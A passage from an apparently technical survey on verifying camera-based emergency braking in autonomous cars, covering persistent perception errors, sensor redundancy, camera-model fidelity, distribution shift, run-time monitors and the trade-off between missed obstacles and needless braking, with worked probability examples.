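| 0.8 | 0.5 s | 0.01 | 0.064 |
| 0.95 | 2 s | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 1 | whole approach | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At r = 0.5, a run of misses lasts only two images on average, but the slower car is about ten million times more likely to break the limit than it would be if misses were independent. If misses were independent, the slower car would be a hundred million times less likely to break the limit than the faster one, whereas at r = 0.95 its risk is only a third lower than the faster car's.

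A shared condition can have a similar effect even if one miss does not cause the next. Suppose it rains on 10% of approaches, and the network misses half the images in rain and 5.6% otherwise, which still averages 10%. If misses are independent within each kind of weather, the car breaks the limit with probability 0.1 × 0.5¹¹, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and nearly all of that risk comes from the rainy approaches.

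Assuming that errors are independent can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. In the pedestrian example of Badithela and colleagues, a car that starts at a speed of 10 needs ten suitable labels in a row, and with independent errors it stops correctly in only 9% of runs. If the network kept its first label throughout each run, the car would stop correctly whenever that label was "pedestrian", which is 67% of the time. Scattered errors do the most harm when a single error is enough to make the car fail. The latched car needs only one detection, so long runs of misses are its main danger.

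### Causes that last longer than a second

The eleven images span one second, and many causes of error last longer than that. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) mentions sun glare, shadows, and an object's distance, colour and material. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) argues that a learned detector is likely to repeat its errors when it sees the same object in nearly the same surroundings.

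*How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by cause and confirmed that small and partly hidden people are hard to detect. Low contrast did not seem to explain the detector's low scores. Small size becomes less of a problem as the car approaches, because an obstacle covers almost three times as much of the image at 30 m as at 50 m. But a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car may stay half hidden until it is too late to brake.

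*The missing link* treats lidar errors caused by rain or snow as independent from one scan to the next, but not those caused by a car's reflective surface, because the surface is the same in every scan. It also says that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably miss it every time. For a camera, even rain can cause persistent errors, since a drop may stay on the lens for many images.

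### Error models with memory

Piazzoni and colleagues built a perception error model, a program that takes the true positions of objects in a simulation and adds errors like those of a real perception system. They connected it to Apollo, an open-source driving program, and had the simulated car follow another vehicle to a red light. The model switched between detecting and missing that vehicle according to a two-state Markov chain. They separately set the overall share of detections and the average time between switches, which ranged up to 10 seconds.

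Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short.

A test with a pedestrian walking across the road produced the opposite result. The model detected the pedestrian in every image but sometimes lost the link to earlier detections, so Apollo treated the pedestrian as a new object and could not calculate a walking speed. When this happened in about half of the images, Apollo failed to predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake. The dangerous pattern of errors therefore depends on how the controller uses each detection.

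The controller also determines how long a gap in detection the car can tolerate. The latched car in the running example can tolerate a full second. In the highway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system sometimes failed to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, and collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

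### What recordings show so far

Piazzoni and colleagues chose the settings of their Markov chain by hand, so their experiments show what effect persistent errors would have but don't measure how persistent the errors of real detectors are. Motro and Ghosh used real recordings from KITTI, a public collection of drives. In one recording, a lidar detector loses a car for three scans, probably because the car is far away and black surfaces absorb laser light, and then detects it again.

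Motro and Ghosh use this case to show how tracking software can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the tracker assigns a 99.9% probability that the car exists, and the detector misses the car in 5% of scans. If misses are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.0125%, and after three misses the tracker's estimate that the car exists falls to 11%. Motro and Ghosh instead give each object a hidden property, "detectable" or "not detectable", which changes as a Markov chain. If the effect of the past halves with each scan, the probability of three misses in a row is about 0.7%, and the tracker's estimate falls only to 87.5%.

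The same halving in the running example would make r equal to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The car would then break the limit about once in 4,000 approaches instead of once in 100 billion.

This halving rate is also an illustration, and the test results give only indirect evidence of the true rate. Motro and Ghosh scored their tracker on misses, false alarms and confused identities, with 100 as a perfect score. Allowing for persistent misses raised the score from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong lidar detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simpler one. The gain may be small because the tracker already allowed for hidden objects separately. KITTI also consists of daytime drives in clear summer weather, so it includes little of the darkness and bad weather that could make a detector miss objects for long periods.

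Allowing for persistent false alarms helped much more, raising the scores from 81.4 to 86.6 and from 60.6 to 74.7. In one recording, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles were together mistaken for a vehicle in several successive scans. A filter that requires detections in two of the last three images would not remove a false alarm like that.

*The missing link* shows how much a safety calculation can depend on the unmeasured rate. It considers a car travelling at up to 40 km/h towards a stopped car, with PointPillars making ten lidar scans a second. The tracker drops an object after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and braking must then lapse for five more scans to cause a crash. The researchers therefore count any approach with at least 14 misses in 55 scans as hazardous.

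PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 uncrowded scans, which gives an upper limit of 6.7% on the miss rate. If misses are independent, the probability of a hazardous approach is at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. If each miss lasted for the whole approach, the probability could reach 6.7%, almost 6,000 times that bound. Even if the detector persistently missed only one stopped car in a thousand, those cars would add 0.001 to the probability, nearly 90 times the bound for independent misses.

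### How each approach copes

A Markov chain whose states contain only distance and speed assumes that the chance of a miss in a given state does not depend on what happened before. Measuring the miss rate separately for each distance does not remove this assumption. The chain still multiplies the rates, so its result can be wrong by many orders of magnitude even if every rate is exact.

The interval models of Cleaveland and colleagues can account for some persistence in misses because they let the miss rate take any value in its interval at each step. The upper bound on collision probability remains valid if the interval contains the miss probability after every possible sequence of earlier results. With r = 0.95 and an overall miss rate of 10%, the miss probability is 95% after a miss and 0.6% after a detection. The interval of 8.2% to 12.0% calculated earlier for 1,000 images contains neither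 value. An interval wide enough to contain both would give a valid bound of 0.95¹¹, or 57%, but the true collision probability is 6%.

Persistence also makes a test less informative. A test on n successive images measures the average miss rate about as precisely as one on n(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) independent images, where λ is the miss probability after a miss minus the miss probability after a detection. Here λ is 0.944, so a test on 1,000 successive images is about as precise as one on 29 independent images, and the interval should be much wider.

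Proofs with a camera model avoid the problem because they cover every sequence of images the model can produce. In the colour benchmark of Akinwande and colleagues, the sun may jump between images, but the proof also covers runs with a fixed sun, like the 150 simulated drives that supplied the training images. However, a cell may fail because of a sequence that could never occur. For example, low sun might hide the obstacle in every even-numbered image and high sun in every odd-numbered one. A sun that jumped back and forth could then hide it throughout, while any fixed sun would leave it visible in about half the images. Engineers could exclude such runs by making the sun's height part of the state and holding it constant, but this would multiply the number of cells.

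In falsification, the number of runs needed to find a failure depends on how the simulator chooses conditions. Suppose the network misses the obstacle at 10% of sun heights. A simulator that picks a new height at random for every image would need about 100 billion runs to produce eleven misses in a row, but one that picks a height at random for each run and keeps it throughout would need about ten.

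Perception contracts can address persistence directly because they can limit errors across a sequence of images, for example to "at most ten misses before the first detection". Engineers then have to check the contract on whole approaches rather than separate images, as in the earlier example with 999 approaches.

### Adding memory to the model

The simplest way to model dependent errors in a Markov chain is to include the previous detection result in each state. This doubles the number of states and replaces the single miss rate with two, one after a miss (r) and one after a detection. Engineers can estimate r from video by counting how often one miss follows another.

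One step of memory may not be enough. Suppose the network never detects 2% of obstacles and misses each of the others in 8.2% of images, independently from one image to the next, so that the average miss rate is again 10%. Then r measured from the video would be 0.27, and a chain with one step of memory would predict that the car breaks the limit about twice in 10 million approaches. The car would actually break it in 2% of approaches, about 100,000 times as often.

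Engineers can detect this problem by checking how the probability of a miss changes with the number of consecutive misses before it. In this example, the probability is 27% after one miss, 77% after two in a row and 98% after three. If the probability keeps rising, some lasting cause is missing from the state. A hidden property like that of Motro and Ghosh can represent such a cause without identifying it, provided that the property can last for a whole approach.

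If engineers know the cause, they can add it to the state or build a separate model for each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* does this for bright and dark taxiing images, as described earlier. But this approach requires a labelled dataset for every condition, so it can't account for causes the team hasn't thought of.

### What a second sensor adds

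A radar or lidar can detect an obstacle while the camera is blinded, unless the same cause affects both. Suppose the camera and the radar each fail to detect the obstacle in time in one approach out of 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects it. Let β be the share of each sensor's failures that come from causes affecting both. The probability that both fail is then 0.001β + (0.001(1 − β))².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both sensors fail | Improvement over one sensor |
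|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |

However reliable the second sensor is otherwise, it cannot reduce the risk by more than a factor of 1/β.

Some causes of error affect mainly one type of sensor. Glare affects cameras, while Piazzoni and colleagues list dark surfaces as a problem for lidar and metal objects as a problem for radar. Distance affects all of them, and a parked van can block the view of every sensor on the car. Errors also depend on the software. In one KITTI scene, Motro and Ghosh's strong lidar detector missed a partly hidden car that their simpler lidar detector found. But two networks trained on the same images might both fail to recognise an unusual vehicle.

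A second channel can also be a simple program that checks the first. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) points out that a monitor simpler than the main perception system can detect only some of its errors. Engineers therefore have to measure how often the monitor catches the dangerous ones.

### The data that would settle the question

For a given car, engineers need recordings of complete approaches, with the true distance and the network's output for each image in sequence. From these they can calculate the share of approaches in which the network detects nothing before the last distance at which braking can begin. This share already includes the effect of errors that persist from one image to the next. If the car has two sensors, both must record the same approaches so that engineers can count how often they fail together.

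The recordings also need enough labelled images per second. The nuScenes data that Badithela and colleagues used in 2023 has two labelled images a second, so a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m between them. Such data cannot show whether a miss lasts for one camera image or five.

Cleaveland and colleagues' 500 simulated approaches come closer to what is needed. The car moved at 6 m/s and took an image about every 0.6 m, so using every third or fourth image would roughly reproduce the running example. If the network detected the obstacle in time in all 500 approaches, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about 0.6% of such approaches, whether or not its errors in successive images are independent. But the obstacle was always a red Toyota Prius, so engineers cannot use these recordings to estimate how often the network would persistently miss other kinds of obstacle.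 For that, they would need approaches to many different vehicles and pedestrians, in roughly the proportions and conditions that drivers meet.

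## Whether a result about a model holds for the real camera and road

A vehicle that has been proved safe in a model can still crash in reality. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes four neural-network controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by lidar. Another team had trained the controllers in simulation and proved them safe there. On a real track, three of them completed 80% to 90% of the recorded runs safely, and the fourth completed none. The proofs had assumed that the lidar never lost a pulse, but metal surfaces reflected some pulses away, so the lidar reported gaps where there were walls. Covering those surfaces made crashes much rarer.

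Each approach to verifying emergency braking depends on a similar assumption, and each needs different evidence to support it.

| Approach | What stands in for the road | Evidence that can link the two |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | a simulator | repeating the failures on a test track |
| Proof with a camera model | generated images | comparison with real images |
| Collision probability | error rates from test images | new measurements in the conditions of use |
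| Perception contract | a limit on perception error | real drives that stay within the limit |

### Measuring the fidelity of a camera model

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues compared camera models for the braking benchmark on 2,487 images held out of training. Each model drew the scene at a recorded distance, and the researchers compared the result with the recorded image. One of their measures was structural similarity (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images. A window of 7 by 7 pixels moves across both, and at each position the score is:

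SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two patches, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high if both patches are light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the image is the average over all positions, and identical images score 1.

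Suppose half the pixels in a patch have a brightness of 0.3 and half 0.7. One copy of the patch keeps the pattern but is 0.2 too bright everywhere, and another has a uniform brightness of 0.5. Both have a root-mean-square error of 0.2, but the brighter copy has an SSIM of 0.95 and the uniform one 0.02.

| Benchmark version | Camera model | Weights | Root-mean-square error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
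| Colour | earlier generative network | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Colour | new model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |
| Greyscale | earlier generative network | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Greyscale | new model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |

The earlier networks get the average brightness about right but lose the shapes in the scene. But the comparison somewhat favours the new models, because their training directly rewards a high SSIM. The new colour model also receives the true height of the sun for each image, while the earlier networks use a fixed middle setting for their latent variables.

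The most complete proof, in which Akinwande and colleagues resolved every greyscale cell, uses the earlier network, which is the least faithful model, with a score of 0.449. They report no proof with the better greyscale model. All the test images came from the CARLA simulator, so even a perfect score would show only that a model had copied the simulator. No formal guarantee links the models to a real camera, so the researchers suggest training on real camera data next.

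An image can have a high SSIM even if the obstacle is missing. The benchmark's images are 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 676 window positions. A distant obstacle that covers 2 by 2 pixels appears in only 64 of them. An otherwise perfect image without the obstacle could therefore score about 0.9, higher than any model in the table.

### Comparing what the car does with the images

Waite and colleagues likewise warn that pixel differences can be misleading, and they prefer to compare how the system responds to real and modelled data. Engineers can compare the network's estimates, the controller's commands or the number of crashes. For braking, engineers could check whether the network estimates the same distance from a generated image as from a real one.

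Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, include such a comparison in training. Their camera model draws exactly one image for each state. Training minimises:

image error + λ × (command for the generated image − command for the real image)²

λ sets the weight of the commands relative to the image. On four simulated tasks, including emergency braking, the resulting errors in the controller's commands were 1.6 to 16.9 times smaller than with a generative network that has latent variables. The car's path also stayed closer to its path with the original images.

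Removing the latent variables makes proofs easier, but it removes all variation in light and weather. A proof with the resulting model covers only one appearance of the scene at each distance, while the colour model of Akinwande and colleagues covers every height of the sun. A deterministic model can therefore be more accurate in the conditions it represents but cover fewer of those a driver meets.

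An early version of the paper by Geng and colleagues shows how to add a margin for the model's errors. The researchers start the original system and the model from the same state and record the largest difference between their paths. After many such pairs of runs, conformal prediction gives a bound Δ that the difference in a new run has at most, say, a 5% chance of exceeding. The researchers then enlarge the computed set of states by Δ. If Δ were 2 m for a braking car, a proof that the modelled car stops at least 7 m from the obstacle would mean that the real car has at least a 95% chance of stopping at least 5 m away.

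The faster errors grow, the more this margin reduces the share of successful starting cells that the method can confirm. For the hill-climbing car, that share fell only from 96% to 94%. For a cart balancing a pole, where a small error soon becomes a large one, it fell from 85% to 13%. The researchers enlarged only the set for the final moment, which is enough if the requirement concerns only where the system ends up. A braking car can collide at any moment, so engineers would have to enlarge the set at every step.

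The "real" runs in these experiments used images from the original simulator. The revised version of the paper, which adds the braking task, leaves transfer to a real system for future work.

### Modelling the noise of a real sensor

Waite and colleagues used recordings from a real vehicle. They split the sensor model into an ideal part, which follows from the geometry of the track, and a noise part learned from data. A generative network can imitate gradual changes such as blur and contrast, but lost laser pulses appear and disappear abruptly, so they trained a classifier to predict which of the 21 rays in a lidar scan would be lost. The model then sets those rays to the lidar's maximum range.

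They trained the classifier on 115 real runs, then simulated the four controllers with the noise added. The simulated figures below come from the version of the noise model that they later used in a proof.

| Controller | Safe runs on the real track | Safe runs in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 0% | 29% |

The noise model correctly identifies the worst controller, which the earlier proofs did not. But it makes all four controllers look safer than they were, so it is not conservative. The comparison is also not fully independent, because the researchers used all the real runs for training, leaving none for a separate test.

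They then added a network that cleans the scans and proved that controller 2, with this noise, takes a right-hand turn safely from a range of starting positions. They left testing the verified car on the real track for future work.

### When the conditions change

An error rate can change when the images come from different conditions than those in which it was measured, a problem called distribution shift. In the CARLA experiment with YOLO11 described earlier, for example, the detection rates came from a car driving at a constant 6 m/s, but the braking tests started at 20 m/s. In a real car, images blur more at higher speeds, and hard braking tips the front of the car down, which moves the obstacle within the image. The observed crash rate still fell within the computed interval, but that does not show that rates measured at 6 m/s would hold for a real camera at 20 m/s.

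Collecting more images in the old conditions narrows the confidence interval without making it any more relevant to the new ones. Suppose the collision probability is p in tested conditions, and a share q of approaches takes place in conditions that nobody has tested. The overall probability can then be as high as:

(1 − q) × p + q

If p is one in a million and q is 1%, this upper limit is about 1%, almost all of it from the untested conditions.

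Peper and colleagues developed a way to check whether an old model fits new conditions. They first use their interval model to calculate a probability of safety, 1 − β. They then collect new labelled data and calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. Together, these results guarantee with confidence 1 − γ that a run in the new conditions is safe with probability at least 1 − β.

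The calculation of γ is Bayesian: it treats the unknown error rate as a random quantity and updates its distribution with the new data. For a detector that misses k of n images, if all miss rates m were equally likely beforehand, their probability density afterwards is proportional to:

mᵏ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The confidence is the share of this distribution that lies inside the old interval. Take the interval from 8.2% to 12.0% calculated earlier from 100 misses in 1,000 images:

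| Result in the new conditions | Confidence that the old interval still holds |
|---|---|
| 10 misses in 100 images | 48% |
| 100 misses in 1,000 images | 95% |
| 130 misses in 1,000 images | 16% |
| 200 misses in 1,000 images | almost 0 |
| 50 misses in 1,000 images | almost 0 |

In the last row the network has improved, but the confidence is still almost zero because the calculation measures fit rather than safety. If fewer misses can only make the car safer, engineers could check only the upper limit.

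Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent moving towards a target whose position it could only estimate. The confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 for four data sets from the original conditions, and 0.0000 for ten sets with a large constant error added to the estimates. But these ten cases were easy to recognise because the agent's success rate had fallen from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not tell whether the old model still applied. The agent had no camera, so the experiment does not show how well the method detects changes in real images.

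The reported confidence is also a median over all states, but the guarantee requires the model to fit in every state. Suppose a network in new conditions misses every obstacle between 30 and 32 m but works as before at all other distances. The median would hardly change, even though a car at 20 m/s takes its last useful image in that range.

### Checking images while the car drives

Peper and colleagues' method needs labelled data from the new conditions, but a run-time monitor works without labels because it only checks whether the current image resembles images engineers have already examined.

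Cheng and colleagues used a monitor to support a proof about the Audi steering network. They note that an analysis that allows every possible combination of pixels always finds counterexamples, but in images that no camera on a road would record. They therefore recorded the values inside the network for images from one stretch of the German A9 motorway and restricted the proof to the range of those values. The monitor raises a warning when a value falls outside that range, such as 0.7 from a unit that had always produced values between −0.1 and 0.6.

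Separate ranges for each unit were often too loose for a proof. If two neighbouring units both range from 0 to 1 but always have nearly equal values, separate ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. So the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest differences between the values of neighbouring units.

With such a monitor, an image either satisfies the proof's assumption about internal values or triggers a warning. An SSIM score does not provide this check for the image the car is currently processing. But the proof also relies on a second network to recognise bends in the road, and the monitor does not check whether it does. A similar monitor in a braking system would not catch every obstacle the network misses. If a pedestrian in dark clothing produces the same internal values as an empty road, those values are within their usual ranges and the monitor gives no warning.

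If a monitor recognises a share s of the approaches in untested conditions, and the car always responds safely when it does, the upper limit on the collision probability falls to about p + q × (1 − s). If q is 1%, a monitor that recognises 99% of these approaches still leaves a risk of up to one in 10,000 from untested conditions. To reduce that risk to one in a million, the monitor would have to recognise 99.99% of them.

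### What the car can do after an alarm

Cheng and colleagues' monitor only raises a warning, which may come too late if the driver has to act on it. At 20 m/s, a driver who takes 2 seconds to react covers 40 m before braking and needs another 25 m to stop. If the obstacle is 50 m away when the warning sounds, the car hits it at about 15 m/s.

A second sensor, such as the 30 m radar described earlier, gives the car a better option. To stop 5 m short using the radar alone, the car must travel no faster than:

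v = √(2 × a × (30 − 5))

The radar alone guarantees a safe stop from speeds up to 20 m/s on a dry road (braking at 8 m/s²) and about 16 m/s on a wet road (braking at 5 m/s²). On a dry road, a car travelling at 25 m/s when the alarm sounds could slow to 20 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s², but this would take 2.5 seconds and 56 m, during which the radar alone does not guarantee a safe stop. The response therefore works best when conditions deteriorate gradually, as in thickening fog, and worst when low sun suddenly blinds the camera.

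A car without a second sensor could switch off automatic braking and notify the driver. This is acceptable only if the driver is already in control and paying attention. The car could also brake to a stop at every alarm, but most alarms would probably come when no obstacle was near.

### Tests on physical vehicles

Recent tests on physical vehicles are small compared with the simulations. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) covers more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a limited set of experiments with a real vehicle. Perception also got worse in the real experiments, which supports the prediction from simulation that the tested conditions are harmful, but a few trials cannot confirm the predicted error rates.

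Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, tested a complete braking system on a golf cart at 20 to 30 km/h. When the radar detects an object, a short program checks the corresponding part of the camera image and confirms the object if at least 2.5% of the pixels there lie on edges. The camera stage contains no neural network, and the researchers did not attempt a formal proof.

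The cart braked in all 33 staged approaches to pedestrians, bicycles and other obstacles, but its true rate of failing to brake in such approaches could still be as high as 8.7% at 95% confidence. It also braked in all three runs in which the objects stood outside its path.

The study's labelled sample gives no evidence that the camera stage works worse in the dark, even though its precision was about 77% in daylight and 27% in the evening. Akula and colleagues attribute the lower evening figure to street lights and reflections. But their published figures imply that the program wrongly confirmed image regions without an obstacle at almost the same rate in both conditions, 42 of 80 by day and 38 of 78 in the evening. Precision fell because only 14 of the 92 evening regions contained an obstacle, compared with 145 of 225 by day.

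### Evidence that would carry a proof over to the road

For a proof with a camera model, real and generated images need not look alike, as long as the network's responses to the real ones fall within the range that the proof covers. Engineers could test this on recordings of real approaches with accurately measured distances:

1. Run the perception network on each real image and note its distance estimate.
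2. Find the lowest and highest estimates that the network gives for the camera model's images at the same distance.
3. Count the approach as covered only if every real estimate lies between these limits.

The braking controller receives only the estimate and the speed, so it cannot distinguish a covered approach from one in the model. The proof already allows the generated image to change freely from one step to the next. If the car also moves as the equations predict, every covered approach from a verified starting state ends safely, and therefore:

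probability of collision ≤ probability that an approach is not covered

If 300 independent approaches were all covered, the probability of an uncovered one would be below 1% with 95% confidence. This holds even if errors persist from one image to the next, because the engineers count whole approaches. Showing that the probability is below one in a million, at the same confidence, would take about three million approaches, as many as testing the whole car would take. The approaches would also have to represent the obstacles, roads and weather that drivers meet.

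The brakes need separate evidence. *ScenicProver* (2025) presents a framework that combines proofs, test results and assumptions about separate parts of a system into one guarantee. In its example, a car must keep its distance from the one ahead. The researchers assume that a full braking command slows the car by a stated amount with a probability of at least 99%, and they leave outside testing to establish this with 99.9% confidence. That would take 688 successful braking tests in a row. Even then, without further evidence about the brakes, the guarantee could not exceed 99% when the car needs full braking, however well the camera model matched the road.

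Engineers would have to renew part of this evidence after each change to the car. If they retrain the network, they can run the new version on the stored recordings and recalculate the limits. If they change the camera or mount it higher, they have to drive the approaches again, because the old recordings no longer match what the camera would record.

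## How to weigh missed obstacles against needless braking, and how much risk is acceptable

A network that reported an obstacle in every image would never miss one, but it would make the car undrivable. Detectors usually give each image a score and report an obstacle if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Cars are almost never about to collide, so even a low false-alarm rate can cause frequent needless braking. At 10 images a second and one false alarm per 10,000 images, latched braking would stop the car needlessly 3.6 times an hour.

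A needless stop can itself cause a crash. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 15 m apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car suddenly brakes at 8 m/s², the second hits it after 2 seconds at a relative speed of 12 m/s, even though its driver brakes equally hard. If the first car brakes at only 2.45 m/s² (0.25 g), the second driver can keep the gap above 11 m by braking at 8 m/s².

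### The precision and recall sweep

In 2021, Badithela and colleagues varied precision and recall in their pedestrian example, using a car with a maximum speed of 5. In their confusion matrix for precision p and recall r, the network detects a pedestrian with probability r and, when no pedestrian is there, reports one with probability r(1/p − 1)/2. They chose pairs in which precision falls as recall rises, as it usually does. With higher recall, the car stopped more reliably for a pedestrian but also stopped more often when nobody was there.

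The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a car with a maximum speed of 1, because only the last label before the stopping point matters. The pairs below are illustrative.

| Precision | Recall | Stops for a pedestrian | Stops for nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 60% | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 80% | 4.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 95% | 12% |

The best pair depends on how often pedestrians are present. If a pedestrian is present at 1% of crossings, then over 10,000 crossings the first network misses 40 pedestrians and causes about 160 needless stops, while the last misses 5 and causes about 1,180. Using the last network instead of the first therefore adds about 29 needless stops for each extra pedestrian detected. Most people would accept that trade-off at walking pace, but perhaps not on a motorway.

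Needless stops were also more common when another object stood on the pavement than when the pavement was empty. A car slows down when it correctly recognises the object, and a few wrong labels are then enough to make it stop.

### Waiting for more than one detection

The controller can filter out false alarms by braking only after several detections in a row. If it requires three and errors are independent, the probability of a false trigger at any image is (1/10,000)³, or 10⁻¹². At 36,000 images an hour, that is 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ needless stops an hour, or one in about 28 million hours.

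The cost is a higher risk of braking too late. In the running example, all three detections must now fall within the eleven images from 50 m to 30 m. Let Q(n) be the probability that n images contain no run of three detections. With a miss rate of 10%, such a sequence can start with a miss (probability 0.1), a detection and then a miss (0.09), or two detections and then a miss (0.081). After the miss, the count starts again:

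Q(n) = 0.1 × Q(n−1) + 0.09 × Q(n−2) + 0.081 × Q(n−3)

Q(0), Q(1) and Q(2) are 1, because three detections require at least three images. The formula gives Q(3) = 0.271, Q(5) = 0.125, Q(7) = 0.033, Q(9) = 0.009 and Q(11) = 0.0028. The probability of breaking the 5 m limit thus rises from 10⁻¹¹ to about 0.0028, or one approach in 360.

Other rules fall between these extremes. To compare them, suppose a car meets an obstacle like this once in 1,000 hours, every breach of the limit counts as a crash, and one in 1,000 needless stops causes an equally severe crash.

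| Detections needed to brake | Needless stops per hour | Probability of breaking the limit | Crashes per hour, both causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 in a row | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 of the last 3 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 of the last 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 in a row | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0028 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

On these assumptions, the three-of-the-last-five rule is best, and it produces both fewer missed obstacles and fewer false alarms than the two-in-a-row rule. Tolerating an isolated miss only slightly weakens a rule's protection against false alarms.

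The best rule changes with speed, however. At 25 m/s only three images arrive in time, so under the three-of-the-last-five rule the obstacle must be detected in all three, and the car breaks the limit in 27% of approaches. Requiring detection in two of the last three images reduces this to 2.8%. A controller could therefore require less confirmation when time is short.

These figures also hold only if errors are independent, but false alarms can persist from one image to the next, as misses can. If one false alarm in 100 came from a shadow or sign that the network misclassified as an obstacle in three or more consecutive images, the three-in-a-row rule would allow a needless stop about every 28 hours, a million times as often as calculated.

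### Working back from a tolerable risk

Engineers can also start from a tolerable risk, as in the detection rates derived earlier for the pedestrian crossing. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, argue that safety requirements should limit perceptual uncertainty in each driving situation so that the crash risk stays reasonable. Suppose the car in the running example may break the limit at most once in a million approaches and stop needlessly at most once in 10,000 hours. If errors are independent, each braking rule sets different limits for the network:

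| Detections needed to brake | Highest miss rate | Highest false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.0000003% |
| 2 of the last 3 | 11% | 0.004% |
| 3 of the last 5 | 6.5% | 0.08% |
| 3 in a row | 0.9% | 0.14% |

A supplier would find the first row's requirement almost impossible to meet, because it allows only about three false alarms in a billion images. The other rows require fewer misses but allow thousands of times more false alarms.

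For most systems no such formula exists, and engineers have to estimate the risk by simulation. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, describe the network by a few performance figures η, such as its detection rate and field of view, and look for every combination that is safe enough:

I = {η : probability of failure with η < γ}

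Here γ is the tolerable probability of failure. The direct method is to simulate each combination of error sizes many times. For a pendulum that a controller had to keep upright using camera images, the researchers varied the size of the errors in the estimated angle and rotation speed. The direct method took 10,000 runs for each of 441 combinations, or 4.41 million runs in total.

Their faster method chooses each run based on earlier results, concentrating on combinations that look safe or have had few runs. It also shares results between neighbouring combinations, since a slightly larger error should change the risk only slightly. It accepts a combination as safe when, given the results so far, the probability that its failure rate is below γ exceeds 95%. With γ set to 10%, the method found most of the safe combinations within 500 runs, and after 2,000 runs it had wrongly accepted two combinations.

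Katz and colleagues then applied the method to a camera system that detects other aircraft. They varied the field of view and two numbers describing how detection falls off with distance, and accepted combinations with less than a 30% probability of a near mid-air collision in a simulated encounter. In both tests, the method needed fewer simulations than the existing methods they compared it with.

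Both thresholds are far looser than a braking system would need. If each combination is judged only on its own test runs, 28 runs without a failure are enough to accept it at γ = 10%, but accepting it at γ = one in a million takes about three million. Sharing results between neighbouring combinations reduces the number, but only if the risk changes smoothly between them.

### Training on the errors that matter

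A tolerable risk can also guide the training of the network. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, define a risk function ρ(s, ε), the expected future cost of making error ε in state s. A more cautious version averages over only the worst outcomes. The importance of perception in a state is the difference between the worst error and no error:

w(s) = largest value of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

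For the latched car of the running example, with a miss rate of 10% and a cost of 1 for breaking the limit, w is the probability that the network also misses the obstacle in every later image that could still save the car:

| Distance | Importance of detecting the obstacle in this image |
|---|---|
| 50 m | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 40 m | 0.00001 |
| 32 m | 0.1 |
| 30 m | 1 |
| 28 m | 0 (already too late) |

Ordinary training treats a miss at 50 m and a miss at 30 m alike. Corso and colleagues instead generated more training images in states where w is high, and added a multiple of ρ to the training loss. They tested this on 1,000 simulated encounters between aircraft that would all end in a near mid-air collision if neither aircraft took avoiding action. Compared with ordinary training, choosing the images by risk cut near-collisions by 33%, and using both changes cut them by 37%. Changing the loss alone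 helped only slightly.

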